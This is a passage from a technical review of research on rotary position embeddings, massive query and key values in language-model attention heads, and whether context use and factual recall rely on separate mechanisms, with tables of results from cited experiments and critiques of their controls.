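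Models also learn to suppress fast pairs at long distances. In *HiSA*, Borbely, Salzmann and Verscheure (2026) removed one pair's contribution over one range of distances and measured how much the attention output changed. They then repeated the measurement with that pair's key entries taken from an unrelated document. If removing the contribution changes the output less with the real key entries than with the unrelated ones, the model has learned to suppress that contribution.

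In SmolLM-135M, a small model trained on about 600 billion tokens, this was true of 87–95% of cases where one of the eight fastest pairs had turned by more than half a circle. Suppression develops slowly during training. In a model that Borbely and colleagues trained, the share for rotations between half a circle and a full circle rose from 33% after 1 billion tokens to 48% after 2.7 billion.

Borbely and colleagues then trained models in which a pair contributes only until it has turned a quarter circle. These models computed 29% of the usual query-key products but predicted text slightly better. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.880 instead of 2.906 with 135 million parameters, and 2.575 instead of 2.587 with 360 million. They did not test retrieval.

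Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with RoPE to find a seven-digit number in texts of 2,048 tokens, then doubled the length of the texts. The standard model's retrieval heads attended to the number in some texts and gave it almost no attention in others. The heads attended to it much more consistently when each pair of query and key dimensions was cut off after rotating a full circle. However, applying the same cut-off to Llama-3.1-8B, which was already trained, lowered its long-context score from 38.2 to 35.2. A model trained with all its pairs can evidently come to depend on some rotations that a new model could do without.

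### Choosing tokens with a few dimensions

If retrieval mainly needs to match content, a head should find the relevant tokens with far fewer than 128 dimensions. *Full Attention Strikes Back* tested this in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. For each retrieval head, it trained a small matrix that reduces queries and keys to 16 dimensions before RoPE rotates them, then selected tokens by how well these short vectors matched. This method found over 90% of what the full computation would have found, without any information about position.

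The head then applied ordinary attention, with all its dimensions, to the selected tokens. Only 15% of heads worked this way, and the rest attended only to the latest 8,192 tokens and four sink tokens at the start. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the reduced model scored 85.5 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original.

The number of tokens a head has to select depends strongly on the query. Two tokens received 96.6% of a retrieval head's attention for a needle question, while about 8,000 tokens were needed to reach 90% for the word "Galápagos" in a long passage. Needle tests therefore measure an unusually concentrated kind of retrieval. A head that has lost some of its dimensions might fail differently when the relevant information is spread over thousands of tokens.

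The 16 numbers are learned mixtures of all the dimensions, so their success doesn't show that the slowest 16 dimensions would be enough. *FASA* (2026) is more relevant to that question because it works with the rotary pairs themselves. According to Borbely and colleagues, it uses a few dominant pairs to select tokens, then computes full attention over those tokens. With such a method, it would be simple to also check whether the dominant pairs are the ones with massive values.

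## What happens when the rotation is reduced or removed

Removing the massive values from models trained with RoPE makes them fail at many tasks. But a model may learn to rely on these values even if another design would work equally well, so using context may not require them. One way to test this is to remove RoPE from a trained model, let the model adapt, and check whether it can still retrieve information and whether it still depends on its massive values.

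*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DroPE for a different purpose, to let models handle longer texts than they saw in training. The method removes RoPE from every layer of a trained model, then briefly continues training at the original context length. The model can then infer token order only from the mask that hides later tokens, which is enough in principle. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a weight of 1/10 at position 10 and 1/1,000 at position 1,000, so the head's output depends on position.

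### Why DroPE keeps RoPE for most of training

Gelberg and colleagues argue that RoPE helps a model learn. Without RoPE, a text that repeats a single token produces identical keys at every position. Every head then spreads its attention evenly whatever its query and key matrices contain, so training on that text can't improve those matrices. Real texts vary, but a new model's embeddings are all small and similar, so its early training resembles this case. With RoPE, attention scores differ by distance even when the tokens are the same, so heads that attend to the previous token can form quickly.

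In a model of 494 million parameters trained on about 16 billion tokens, final perplexity was higher the earlier RoPE was removed. It was 21.72 with RoPE throughout, 21.73 when RoPE was absent for the last 2 billion tokens, 22.42 when it was removed halfway through, and 23.77 when the model was trained without it from the start.

Beyond the training length, slowly rotating pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. YaRN, a common remedy, slows these pairs down, but this changes the scores of distant tokens. For example, if a pair turns by 0.001 radians per token and its arrows line up at distance 0, its cosine at 2,000 tokens is −0.42. If YaRN halves the speed to double the usable length, the cosine becomes 0.54. At 10 tokens, the change is negligible. Gelberg and colleagues found that a model with YaRN kept a normal perplexity on long texts, but its retrieval was roughly as poor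 as if the text had been cut to the training length.

### Retrieval without any rotation

DroPE was also applied to SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens. The retraining used 30 to 120 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for the original training. Average accuracy on six commonsense and science benchmarks hardly changed, going from 53.1% to 53.4%. The table shows how often the model found a seven-digit number in longer texts.

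| Method | 2 times the training length | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE with YaRN | 48.3% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| RoPE with LongRoPE2, a later scaling method | 44.2% | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| DroPE | 74.9% | 55.0% | 52.2% |

The 494-million-parameter models provide a cleaner comparison because they share a design and training data but differ in their use of RoPE. One test hid four numbers in a text twice the training length and asked for one of them. The RoPE model never succeeded without YaRN, and succeeded 0.5% of the time with it. The DroPE model succeeded 41.6% of the time, and the model that had never used RoPE succeeded 36.2% of the time. So a model can retrieve information without rotation, even if it was never trained with it.

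DroPE needs one adjustment for long texts, a multiplier on the attention scores. Gelberg and colleagues tuned this multiplier on texts of the target length. At twice the training length, the multiplier was 1.29 for the 494-million-parameter model and 1.07 for SmolLM.

None of these tests measured massive values. Successful retrieval without RoPE is evidence against the need for massive values only if the model no longer has them or no longer depends on them.

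### Massive values in Llama-2-7B before and after DroPE

Gelberg and colleagues also retrained Llama-2-7B without RoPE on 20 billion tokens. Its average score on three long-context tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, but they did not report a needle test for it. Africa's *Massive Activations in DroPE* compares this version with the original Llama-2-7B, but examines massive values in queries and keys rather than massive activations. Africa used ten texts to count the dimensions that exceeded five times the average, then set all those dimensions to zero and measured perplexity.

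| | Original, with RoPE | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|
| Massive values in queries | 1,476 | 901 |
| Massive values in keys | 1,497 | 1,332 |
| Large dimensions in value vectors | 174 | 177 |
| Perplexity, unchanged | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| Perplexity, massive values set to zero | 1,508 | 22.7 |
| Perplexity, as many random dimensions set to zero | 1.31 | 1.49 |

The model has 1,024 heads, so the count fell from about 1.4 query dimensions per head to 0.9. Africa took the queries and keys directly from the matrices that produce them, before any rotation. The decline therefore comes from changes in the model during retraining, not from the missing rotation itself.

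A lower count doesn't necessarily mean the model lost the signal these dimensions carried. Without RoPE, mixing any of a head's dimensions leaves every attention score unchanged, as long as queries and keys are mixed in the same way. Such mixing can turn an entry of 15 in one dimension into entries of about 1.3 in all 128. RoPE prevents this, because mixing pairs with different frequencies changes the scores. After DroPE, some of the signal could survive in entries of ordinary size, which would be neither counted nor zeroed.

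Judging by perplexity, both models depend on their massive values, and the original depends on them more. Africa compares the percentage increases in perplexity and finds an 82-fold difference. Training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale the increase is 7.1 for the original and 2.7 for the DroPE model, a ratio of 2.6. The zeroing was also milder after DroPE, since it removed about a quarter fewer dimensions.

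As in Bayram's perplexity check, the very low starting value suggests that the texts were familiar or repetitive. They included passages from *Moby Dick* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, so the test may measure how well the models reproduce familiar text rather than predict new text.

### Passkeys and facts without RoPE

For the task comparison, Africa used a smaller intervention, replacing only the largest dimension in each head with the average. The table gives accuracy before and after.

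| Task | Trials | Original, with RoPE | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 200 | 89.5% → 57.5% | 79.0% → 88.5% |
| Sports | 100 | 60.0% → 52.0% | 73.0% → 67.0% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 100 | 44.0% → 5.0% | 30.0% → 15.0% |
| Passkey of 5 digits | 20 | 100% → 0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |

The passkey result is the clearest. After both models lost the same kind of entry, the original found no passkeys and the model retrained with DroPE found 12 of 20. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The claim that DroPE made retrieval immune to the intervention is much less certain. With 20 trials, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. The retrained model also found only 12 of 20 before the intervention, so it was already worse than the original at this task.

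Africa reports that the original model lost 94% of its accuracy on contextual tasks and 25% on factual ones, and treats this as replicating Jin and colleagues' result. The factual loss is much larger after correcting for guessing. On Cities, the model fell from 39.5 points above chance to 7.5, a loss of 81%. On Sports it lost 80%, although it started only 10 points above chance. With this correction, the model lost about 80% on facts and 100% on passkeys. That gap is far smaller than in the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, which lost 23–47% of their above-chance accuracy on Cities.

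The film review results add little evidence because both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing even before the intervention. They must often have failed to give a usable verdict. Africa used the base version of Llama-2-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, whereas Jin and colleagues used instruction-tuned models.

After DroPE, overwriting the largest dimension raised accuracy on Cities by 9.5 points. Africa suggests that massive values are leftovers from RoPE training that now interfere with the model. A simpler possibility is that the intervention changed how readily the model answers "true", which can raise a score without improving recall. Setting all the massive values to zero still raised the DroPE model's perplexity 15-fold, which also counts against the leftover explanation.

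The most important missing control is a copy of Llama-2-7B that received the same 20 billion tokens of retraining but kept RoPE. Without this control, the weaker dependence on massive values could be due to the additional training or its data rather than to dropping RoPE. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. A better test would use the three 494-million-parameter models that Gelberg and colleagues trained, one with RoPE, one without it, and one with DroPE. If the model that never used RoPE had no massive values and still found passkeys within its training length, using context would not require massive values.

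### Training with the slowest pairs unrotated

DroPE stops every pair from rotating, so it can't show which rotations matter. Barbero and colleagues stopped only the slow pairs. They reason that these pairs match content but eventually drift out of alignment. If a pair starts out aligned and turns by 0.0001 radians per token, its contribution is zero at a distance of about 15,700 tokens and has the opposite sign at 31,400. Raising RoPE's base postpones the problem. According to *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), raising it from 10,000 to 500,000 increases the number of pairs that never complete a circle within 4,096 tokens from 18 to 32 of 64. Barbero and colleagues propose a variant, p-RoPE, that rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs, so the rest don't drift.

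They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with a context of 8,000 tokens and compared perplexity on two datasets.

| Pairs that rotate | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The model performed no worse without the slowest quarter of its rotations, but the evidence that they are harmful is weaker, because removing them improved perplexity by only 0.5% on one dataset and 0.01% on the other. Removing the fastest quarter instead also made little difference. Barbero and colleagues didn't test retrieval or longer contexts, where they expect removing the slowest rotations to help most.

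Later work supports the modest conclusion. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as little as 10% of the dimensions can match the final loss of full RoPE, while rotating none slows training and can cause sudden jumps in the loss. Wertheimer and colleagues found that in their own variant of RoPE, rotating fewer dimensions gradually helped until performance on long texts collapsed. Gemma 4 already uses p-RoPE in its full-attention layers, but its other layers, which see only a window of recent tokens, still rotate every pair, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers*.

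A pair keeps its large entries when its rotation is stopped. In the Gemma 7B head that detects apostrophes, pair 118 would then make the same contribution at every distance. The head would still strongly prefer the first token by default, and would lose only the extra penalty on distant tokens. The success of p-RoPE is therefore compatible with massive values that produce attention sinks or carry content. It is evidence only against the idea that a model needs slow pairs to suppress distant tokens, and only to the extent that perplexity would reflect such a need.

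### Some slow rotations carry position

In *LeRoPE*, the model learns the frequencies during training, starting from those of RoPE. In models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, training pushed the slowest frequencies close to zero, much as p-RoPE does by hand. But one slow pair kept rotating and came to dominate the position-dependent part of the scores. This pair completes a circle in about 2.2 times the training length. Within the training length, it lowers the scores of other tokens by an amount that depends on their distance, and it closely resembles Jonasson's rotary offset features. In comparable models with fixed frequencies, several pairs shared this role, each contributing much less.

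Beyond the training length, the dominant pair's contribution turned positive and perplexity rose sharply. Slowing only this pair prevented most of the damage. So when rotation speeds are learned, the slowest pairs become insensitive to distance, while a somewhat faster one among the slow pairs measures it.

Shi and colleagues found a similar division with ordinary RoPE. In a trained model with 380 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, they stopped the rotation of two neighbouring pairs at a time and left the queries and keys otherwise unchanged. Stopping pairs 29 and 30 of 32 had almost no effect on six retrieval tasks. Stopping pairs 21 and 22, which take 2,650 and 3,533 tokens to complete a full turn, did more harm than stopping any other two neighbouring pairs. They also trained a new model in which pairs 21 to 31 never rotated.

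| | All pairs rotate | Pairs 21–22 stopped after training | Pairs 21–31 never rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense tasks | 42.7% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Six retrieval tasks | 27.7% | 21.6% | 30.2% |

The model relied on these rotations because it had learned to use them, but an otherwise identical model trained without them did at least as well. This is stronger evidence for learned dependence than Africa's comparison, because the models share the same design and training data. However, it concerns only the rotation of the pairs, not the size of their entries.

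Most of the loss was in three tasks that include some prompts long enough to fill the context. On FDA, which asks for facts from regulatory documents, accuracy fell from 17.6% to 2.2%, while on SQuAD, which has shorter passages, it fell only from 34.7% to 33.7%. Pairs 21 and 22 are close to where Oka and colleagues' formula places the longest keys. If these pairs also hold this model's massive values, those values do more than carry meaning, because stopping the rotation removes only the pair's dependence on distance.

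The new model also retrieved better beyond its training length, but its accuracy was erratic. In one needle-in-a-haystack test, it scored 99% at 2,560 tokens, 24% at 3,072 and 80% at 3,584. Shi and colleagues suggest that the remaining pairs had jointly learned to represent long distances, so removing the slow rotations did not make retrieval independent of position.

### Slowing the slowest pairs in a trained model

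Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, reduced the slow rotations gradually instead of stopping them at a fixed cut-off. They multiplied the frequencies of the 20 slowest pairs of Llama-3-8B by weights that fall smoothly from 1 to 0, then trained the model further on 21 billion tokens to extend its context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. For comparison, they trained one version with ordinary RoPE and another with a hard cut-off, as in p-RoPE. The table gives scores on the long-context suite HELMET, whose Recall part consists of artificial retrieval tests.

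| Context in tokens | Average: RoPE | Hard cut-off | CoPE | Recall: RoPE | Hard cut-off | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 97.6 | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| 128,000 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 52.7 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| 256,000 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 36.9 | 34.0 |

CoPE has the best average at every length, but most of its advantage at 64,000 tokens comes from summarisation, where it scored 30.9 and ordinary RoPE scored 11.1. Their recall scores were nearly equal at that length. Beyond the training length, both ways of reducing the slow rotations improved recall, and the hard cut-off improved it more. This supports the view that retrieval over very long distances works better when the slowest-rotating pairs respond less to distance.

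Li and colleagues use a theorem about signals to explain why the hard cut-off has a weaker average result. According to the theorem, removing all components below a certain frequency creates ripples, which here would mean spurious attention at certain distances. This assumes that the slow pairs no longer contribute to the attention score. In the method they tested, a pair with a frequency of zero still contributes its full unrotated dot product, so the explanation doesn't quite fit.

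Accuracy on short tasks was about the same with RoPE and CoPE. It was 52.4% with RoPE and 52.5% with CoPE on the word problems in GSM8K, and 62.2% and 62.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Solving word problems and recalling facts don't seem to depend on the slowest rotations, although overwriting the largest query and key entries damages both abilities.

CoPE improved less on ordinary RoPE when Li and colleagues slowed 29 or 34 pairs instead of the default 20. The default starts at pair 44, and Oka and colleagues found the band of longest keys in Llama-3 at pair 43 on average, so the larger settings would also slow that band. This would fit the finding that a trained model depends on the rotation of such pairs but not of the slowest ones. The match is only approximate, because the band's position varies between heads and Li and colleagues also raised RoPE's base, which slowed nearly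 every pair.

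## What the split between using context and recalling facts shows about internal features

Jin and colleagues take the gap between contextual tasks and factual recall as a sign that separate parts of a model handle the two. Neuropsychologists make the same kind of inference from people with brain damage, and their reasons for being cautious about it also apply to language models.

### Single and double dissociation

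A single dissociation occurs when damage harms one ability much more than another. For example, *A consequence of failed sequential learning* (2026) describes people with developmental amnesia, who have severe difficulty redrawing a picture or retelling a story after a delay but can still recognise what they have seen and learn general knowledge. Separate memory systems could explain this, but so could damage to a single system if retelling a story demands more of it.

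The same ambiguity arises in a model. Suppose every task depends on one quantity, h, the share of attention steps that succeed. Suppose also that a factual question needs one successful step and a contextual task needs five.

| | Factual question (h) | Contextual task (h⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, h = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Mild damage, h = 0.9 | 90% | 59% |
| Heavy damage, h = 0.6 | 60% | 8% |

The last row resembles the results of Jin and colleagues, whose models kept 53–62% of their above-chance accuracy on facts and at most 9% on passkeys. Yet this imaginary model has no separate parts for using context and recalling facts.

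If another intervention left the contextual task at 90% and the factual question at 40%, no value of h would fit both scores. A score of 90% on the contextual task requires an h of at least 0.979, and the model would then also answer 98% of the factual questions. Together, the two interventions would form a double dissociation, which would rule out any account in which both abilities rise and fall with one quantity, whatever the shape of the curves. A double dissociation requires that one intervention leave context use worse, and factual recall better, than the other does.

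Bayram uses the term more loosely, to describe the contrast between removing retrieval heads and removing random heads. That comparison shows which heads retrieval depends on, but it involves only one task.

Even a true double dissociation doesn't show that one set of components is solely responsible for one ability. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble the speech of people with aphasia and similar disorders. It used two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. The sets for the two tasks shared heads, but removing only the shared heads never produced the intended disorder. Of 18 sets, only one produced it on both tasks. The heads that seem responsible for a deficit can therefore depend heavily on the task used to find them.

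### Interventions that damage factual recall

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, damaged factual recall by editing the feed-forward blocks of OLMo-2-7B. For each direction in a weight matrix, they estimated how sharply prediction error rises when the weights change in that direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens. The average is high for directions that many texts use and low for a direction that matters only for one memorised passage, because changing the weights in that direction makes no difference to most texts. The researchers removed the directions with low averages from two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

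| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised training text | 3–16% |

The comparison between the two kinds of factual question is well controlled because one benchmark, TriviaQA, appears in both groups, with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Jin and colleagues compare tasks that differ much more, such as judging a film review and locating a city.

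This edit nevertheless does not complete the result for massive values. The edited OLMo-2 kept 74–86% of its accuracy on facts, compared with 53–62% after the overwriting, so the overwriting left both abilities worse than the edit did. The severity of the damage alone could explain both results if mild damage impairs some recall of facts and heavy damage then destroys the use of context.

The results on rare facts come closer to a double dissociation. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. The remaining 22% is below the worst factual result in the overwriting experiment, which was 32% for Llama3-8B on Art. But Jin and colleagues asked mostly about well-known people and places. A fair comparison would apply both interventions to the same model and test it on the same facts.

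Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) provide a better counterpart to the feed-forward edit in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They searched for heads that help a model answer questions worded differently from the relevant passage. For example, such a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add information to the residual stream that makes "Yuki" the next word. They scored each head by how strongly its output from the relevant passage favoured the correct answer, compared with its output from the rest of the text.

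Overwriting the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads among Qwen3-8B's 1,152 reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Overwriting random heads instead left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402. With the 50 highest-scoring heads overwritten, the model still recalled which country a city is in, answered popular trivia and did simple sums about as well as before.

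Together, the query overwrite and the feed-forward edit have the form of a double dissociation. Overwriting the heads' queries reduced retrieval to zero but left factual recall almost intact. The feed-forward edit reduced factual accuracy by up to a quarter but barely affected answers to questions that came with a source text. This is good evidence that context use and factual recall don't depend on one shared quantity, although the two experiments used different models and tasks. Neither experiment targeted massive values specifically.

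Gema and colleagues also define a dissociation score, which is the relative loss in retrieval minus the relative loss on tasks that need no retrieval. Their score for Qwen3-8B is close to 1. Calculated from passkey retrieval and chance-corrected fact recall, the score is between 0.4 and 0.6 for the three models of Jin and colleagues. Overwriting the largest entries in every head is therefore much less selective than disabling 50 well-chosen heads.

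### Heads for context and heads for facts

Early research located stored facts mainly in the feed-forward blocks. Geva and colleagues (2023) then worked out how attention helps recall them. In their account, early feed-forward blocks add facts about a subject, such as Poland, to the vector at the subject's last token. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract the fact needed to answer the question.

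*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found two heads that carry the name of a country to the final position, where the model predicts its capital. One also does part of the recall, because its matrices turn country vectors into vectors that favour capital cities. The other only moves the name and is also active in tasks that rely entirely on the prompt, so disturbing it would harm both factual recall and the use of context.

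Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that contradicted facts the model had stored. Each prompt gave a false capital, for instance London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. For each head in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much its output favoured "Warsaw" over "London". They found memory heads, which favour the stored answer, and in-context heads, which favour the answer in the prompt.

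Multiplying the value vectors of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88% and cut the share of stored answers to 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's effect, so its output counts against the stored answer, whereas switching the head off would only remove its contribution. Adjusting an in-context head worked less well, and shifting the model's answers towards the stored one was harder than shifting them towards the one in the prompt.

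These results show which of two available answers the model gives, not whether it can still produce the other one. Jin and colleagues concluded that the damaged models could no longer process false statements about cities, but the models may still have processed them, with the stored facts now outweighing them. Yu and colleagues also found that models give the stored answer more often for countries that are common in the training data, so this outcome is more likely for a famous city such as New York.

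*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja et al., 2025), a broader survey of heads, traces answers back through the model when the prompt contains both a question and retrieved documents. It likewise distinguishes in-context heads, which process instructions and retrieve relevant information, from parametric heads, which hold knowledge about how things are related. Since parametric heads are attention heads, factual recall does not depend on the feed-forward blocks alone. Some heads contribute to both context use and recall, as Li, Chen and Tong found.

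### Why factual recall survives at all

If attention heads have to fetch facts from the subject's token, overwriting queries and keys should harm factual recall too. Recall did fall, but the models kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy, which needs explaining.

The model can still recall facts partly because the overwriting doesn't change the feed-forward blocks. These blocks can still add facts to the vector for "Tokyo" if the early layers have combined the pieces of the name correctly. Attention then only has to move the result a few tokens.

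Short prompts also help. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 12-token statement still gives the city 8%, enough to pass on a usable amount of information about it, whereas each token in a 400-token film review gets only 0.25%. The same applies to Gema and colleagues' work, where the factual questions are one line long and the retrieval texts are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

The survival of factual recall also counts against the claim that massive values carry the meaning of the text. A city's name is part of the prompt, just as a passkey is, so if heads needed massive values to recognise the content of any token, they should have trouble finding the city too. Either other dimensions carry enough of that content, or the prompt is short enough that heads don't need to match tokens precisely.

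### Constant or content

Interpretability researchers usually call a direction in a model's internal state a feature if its size tracks some property of the input and later computation uses it. A number that is the same for every input can be indispensable, but it isn't a feature in this sense. To see which description fits a massive value, split each entry into the average of its dimension over all tokens and the deviation of the particular token:

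x[s, d] = x̄[d] + δ[s, d].

Write a query entry as a + α and the matching key entry as b + β, where a and b are the averages. Their product has four parts:

(a + α)(b + β) = ab + αb + aβ + αβ.

If we ignore rotation, ab and αb are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. aβ raises the scores of the same keys for every query. Only αβ depends on both tokens, so only this part can match a particular question to its answer.

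If a is 15 and the query's deviation α is 1, a difference between two keys contributes 15 times as much to aβ as to αβ. Rotation complicates this slightly because the constant part of a slow pair changes gradually with distance, which produces Jonasson's offset.

Jin and colleagues replaced massive entries with the mean of the whole tensor, which removes both the constant part of each entry and its deviation from that constant. Replacing each entry with its own dimension's average would remove only the deviation. Sink tokens need separate treatment because their keys are unusually far from the average. In the Gemma 7B head that detects apostrophes, for example, giving the first token an ordinary key would remove its thousandfold advantage, although no content would be lost. The table shows whether retrieval should still work under each account of what massive values do.

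| Replacement | They carry content | They suppress distant tokens | They provide a default token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole tensor, or zero | Fails | Fails in long prompts | Fails |
| Own dimension's average at every token | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Own dimension's average, except at sink tokens | Fails | Survives | Survives |

Jin and colleagues ran only the test in the first row, where the three accounts differ least. The averages would have to come from queries and keys before rotation, because rotation turns a constant vector in many different directions. In the equivalent test on massive activations in the residual stream, setting them to zero was ruinous, while setting them to their average was harmless.

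### Evidence from averages and learned constants

The experiment by Gema and colleagues comes closest to this test. According to their description, they replaced each head's query, before rotation, with its average over 50 texts. Retrieval then failed completely, so the 50 heads depend on something in their queries that varies from token to token. But the intervention replaced every dimension of the query, so the necessary variation could lie entirely outside the massive ones.

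A discrepancy in the paper makes even this less certain. Its description of the software says the queries are set to zero, which would also remove the constants. The paper also says that the resulting attention is approximately uniform, as it would be with zero queries. Average queries generally would not produce uniform attention, because they still give more weight to some distances and keys.

*TriAttention* measured how closely queries and keys keep to a single direction in Qwen3-8B and reported values of 0.977–0.980, with similar results for mathematics, code and conversation. If the vectors in a head have similar lengths, deviation from their average makes up only about 4% of their squared length. The paper then used only the average query and average key to predict attention scores as a function of the distance between tokens. The mean correlation with the actual scores was above 0.5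 in versions of Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

*TriAttention* also uses the average query to decide which stored keys to keep during long calculations. It scores each key by how well it matches the average query, combined with a term based on vector lengths. With at most 1,024 tokens in a cache that could otherwise hold 32,000, accuracy on the MATH 500 problems was 68.4%, compared with 69.6% for the full cache. On harder competition problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.9%. The average query thus identifies most of the keys that matter, as the part aβ would suggest. The actual queries still distribute attention among the remaining keys, so the method doesn't show that the average could replace them.

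In some models, much of the constant is stored directly in the weights. Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias to every key. Because this bias is the same for all tokens, *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) subtracts it before storage and adds it back later. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) traced the extreme key dimensions of two reasoning models derived from Qwen to these biases, which reach 402 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A key entry that large comes almost entirely from the bias, which does not depend on the prompt.

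Such a constant can still affect attention through rotation. Suppose a key has a constant vector of length 402 in a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.0001 radians per token, and the query's vector in that pair has length 1 and starts at a right angle to it. Between distances 0 and 1,000, their dot product changes by about 40, or 3.5 after division by √128, which changes the token's relative weight about 35-fold. Deleting only the bias in the massive dimensions would be the reverse of the average test, because it would remove the constant and keep all the content.

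Llama models have no such bias, so their constants must come from something the tokens have in common. Cheng and colleagues found a source for the first layer. Token embeddings all point partly in the same direction, and the query and key matrices respond strongly to that direction, so all tokens get similar queries and keys. The similarity is strong in Gemma-7B and moderate in Llama-3-8B. This also fits the fact that massive values appear in the first layer, before any massive activations exist.

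A typical massive value therefore seems to be mostly constant, which makes it a poor candidate for a feature. Its small deviations from that constant could still be a feature.

### Retrieval, arithmetic and sentiment

Jin and colleagues group tasks involving passkeys, word problems and film reviews as contextual knowledge. All three fail under the same intervention, but other interventions affect them differently, which suggests that they don't all depend on one capability.

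Retrieval involves more than one kind of attention head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. In two Llama models, removing the token-copying heads mostly preserved the ability to translate and to find synonyms and antonyms. The separation was weaker in two other models. Removing the token-copying heads damaged these tasks in Pythia-6.9B, which had much less training, and removing the meaning-copying heads in OLMo-2-7B also harmed the copying of nonsense tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* tested 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on heads that encode the task, and less on heads that find and copy matching tokens.

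Gema and colleagues found a double dissociation that no single capacity for using context can explain. In Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, they compared the effects of disabling the heads they had identified with those of disabling the literal-copying heads found by the needle-in-a-haystack test. Disabling the literal-copying heads did more harm on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs. On BABILong, where the model has to track an object through a story, disabling the literal-copying heads slightly raised accuracy, while disabling the other heads lowered it.

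Arithmetic belongs partly with factual recall. Models could still do simple sums after Gema and colleagues disabled 50 retrieval heads, but did worse at them after Merullo and colleagues edited the feed-forward blocks. One GSM8K problem asked for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160 from the text, in the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. GSM8K alone is therefore a poor measure of context use.

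The representation of sentiment fits the definition of a feature well. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction in the residual stream with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Removing it eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on classifying film reviews. Models represented sentiment at emotional words such as "awful" and also collected it at neutral tokens such as commas and names. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the loss in accuracy.

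Classifying a review's sentiment differs from finding a passkey because the evidence is spread over many words. Attention heads first gather this evidence at intermediate tokens and later read it from there. Losing one word matters little, but a head that copies from unrelated tokens could weaken the summary at every stage. Attention sinks may also matter. In Llama-2-7B, heads could hardly read a summary of sentiment from the first full stop when it carries massive activations, though they can still use later full stops and commas.

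The three tasks may fail together because all of them need attention to work across a prompt of some length, even if they have little else in common. To test this for the reviews, a researcher could overwrite the massive values, read the sentiment direction at the commas and at the last prompt token, and compare the readings with each review's label. If the direction still separated good reviews from bad ones at the commas but not at the last token, the overwriting would have disrupted the transfer of the summary to the end of the prompt. If it separated them at both positions, the model would still have represented the opinion and lost only the request to report it.
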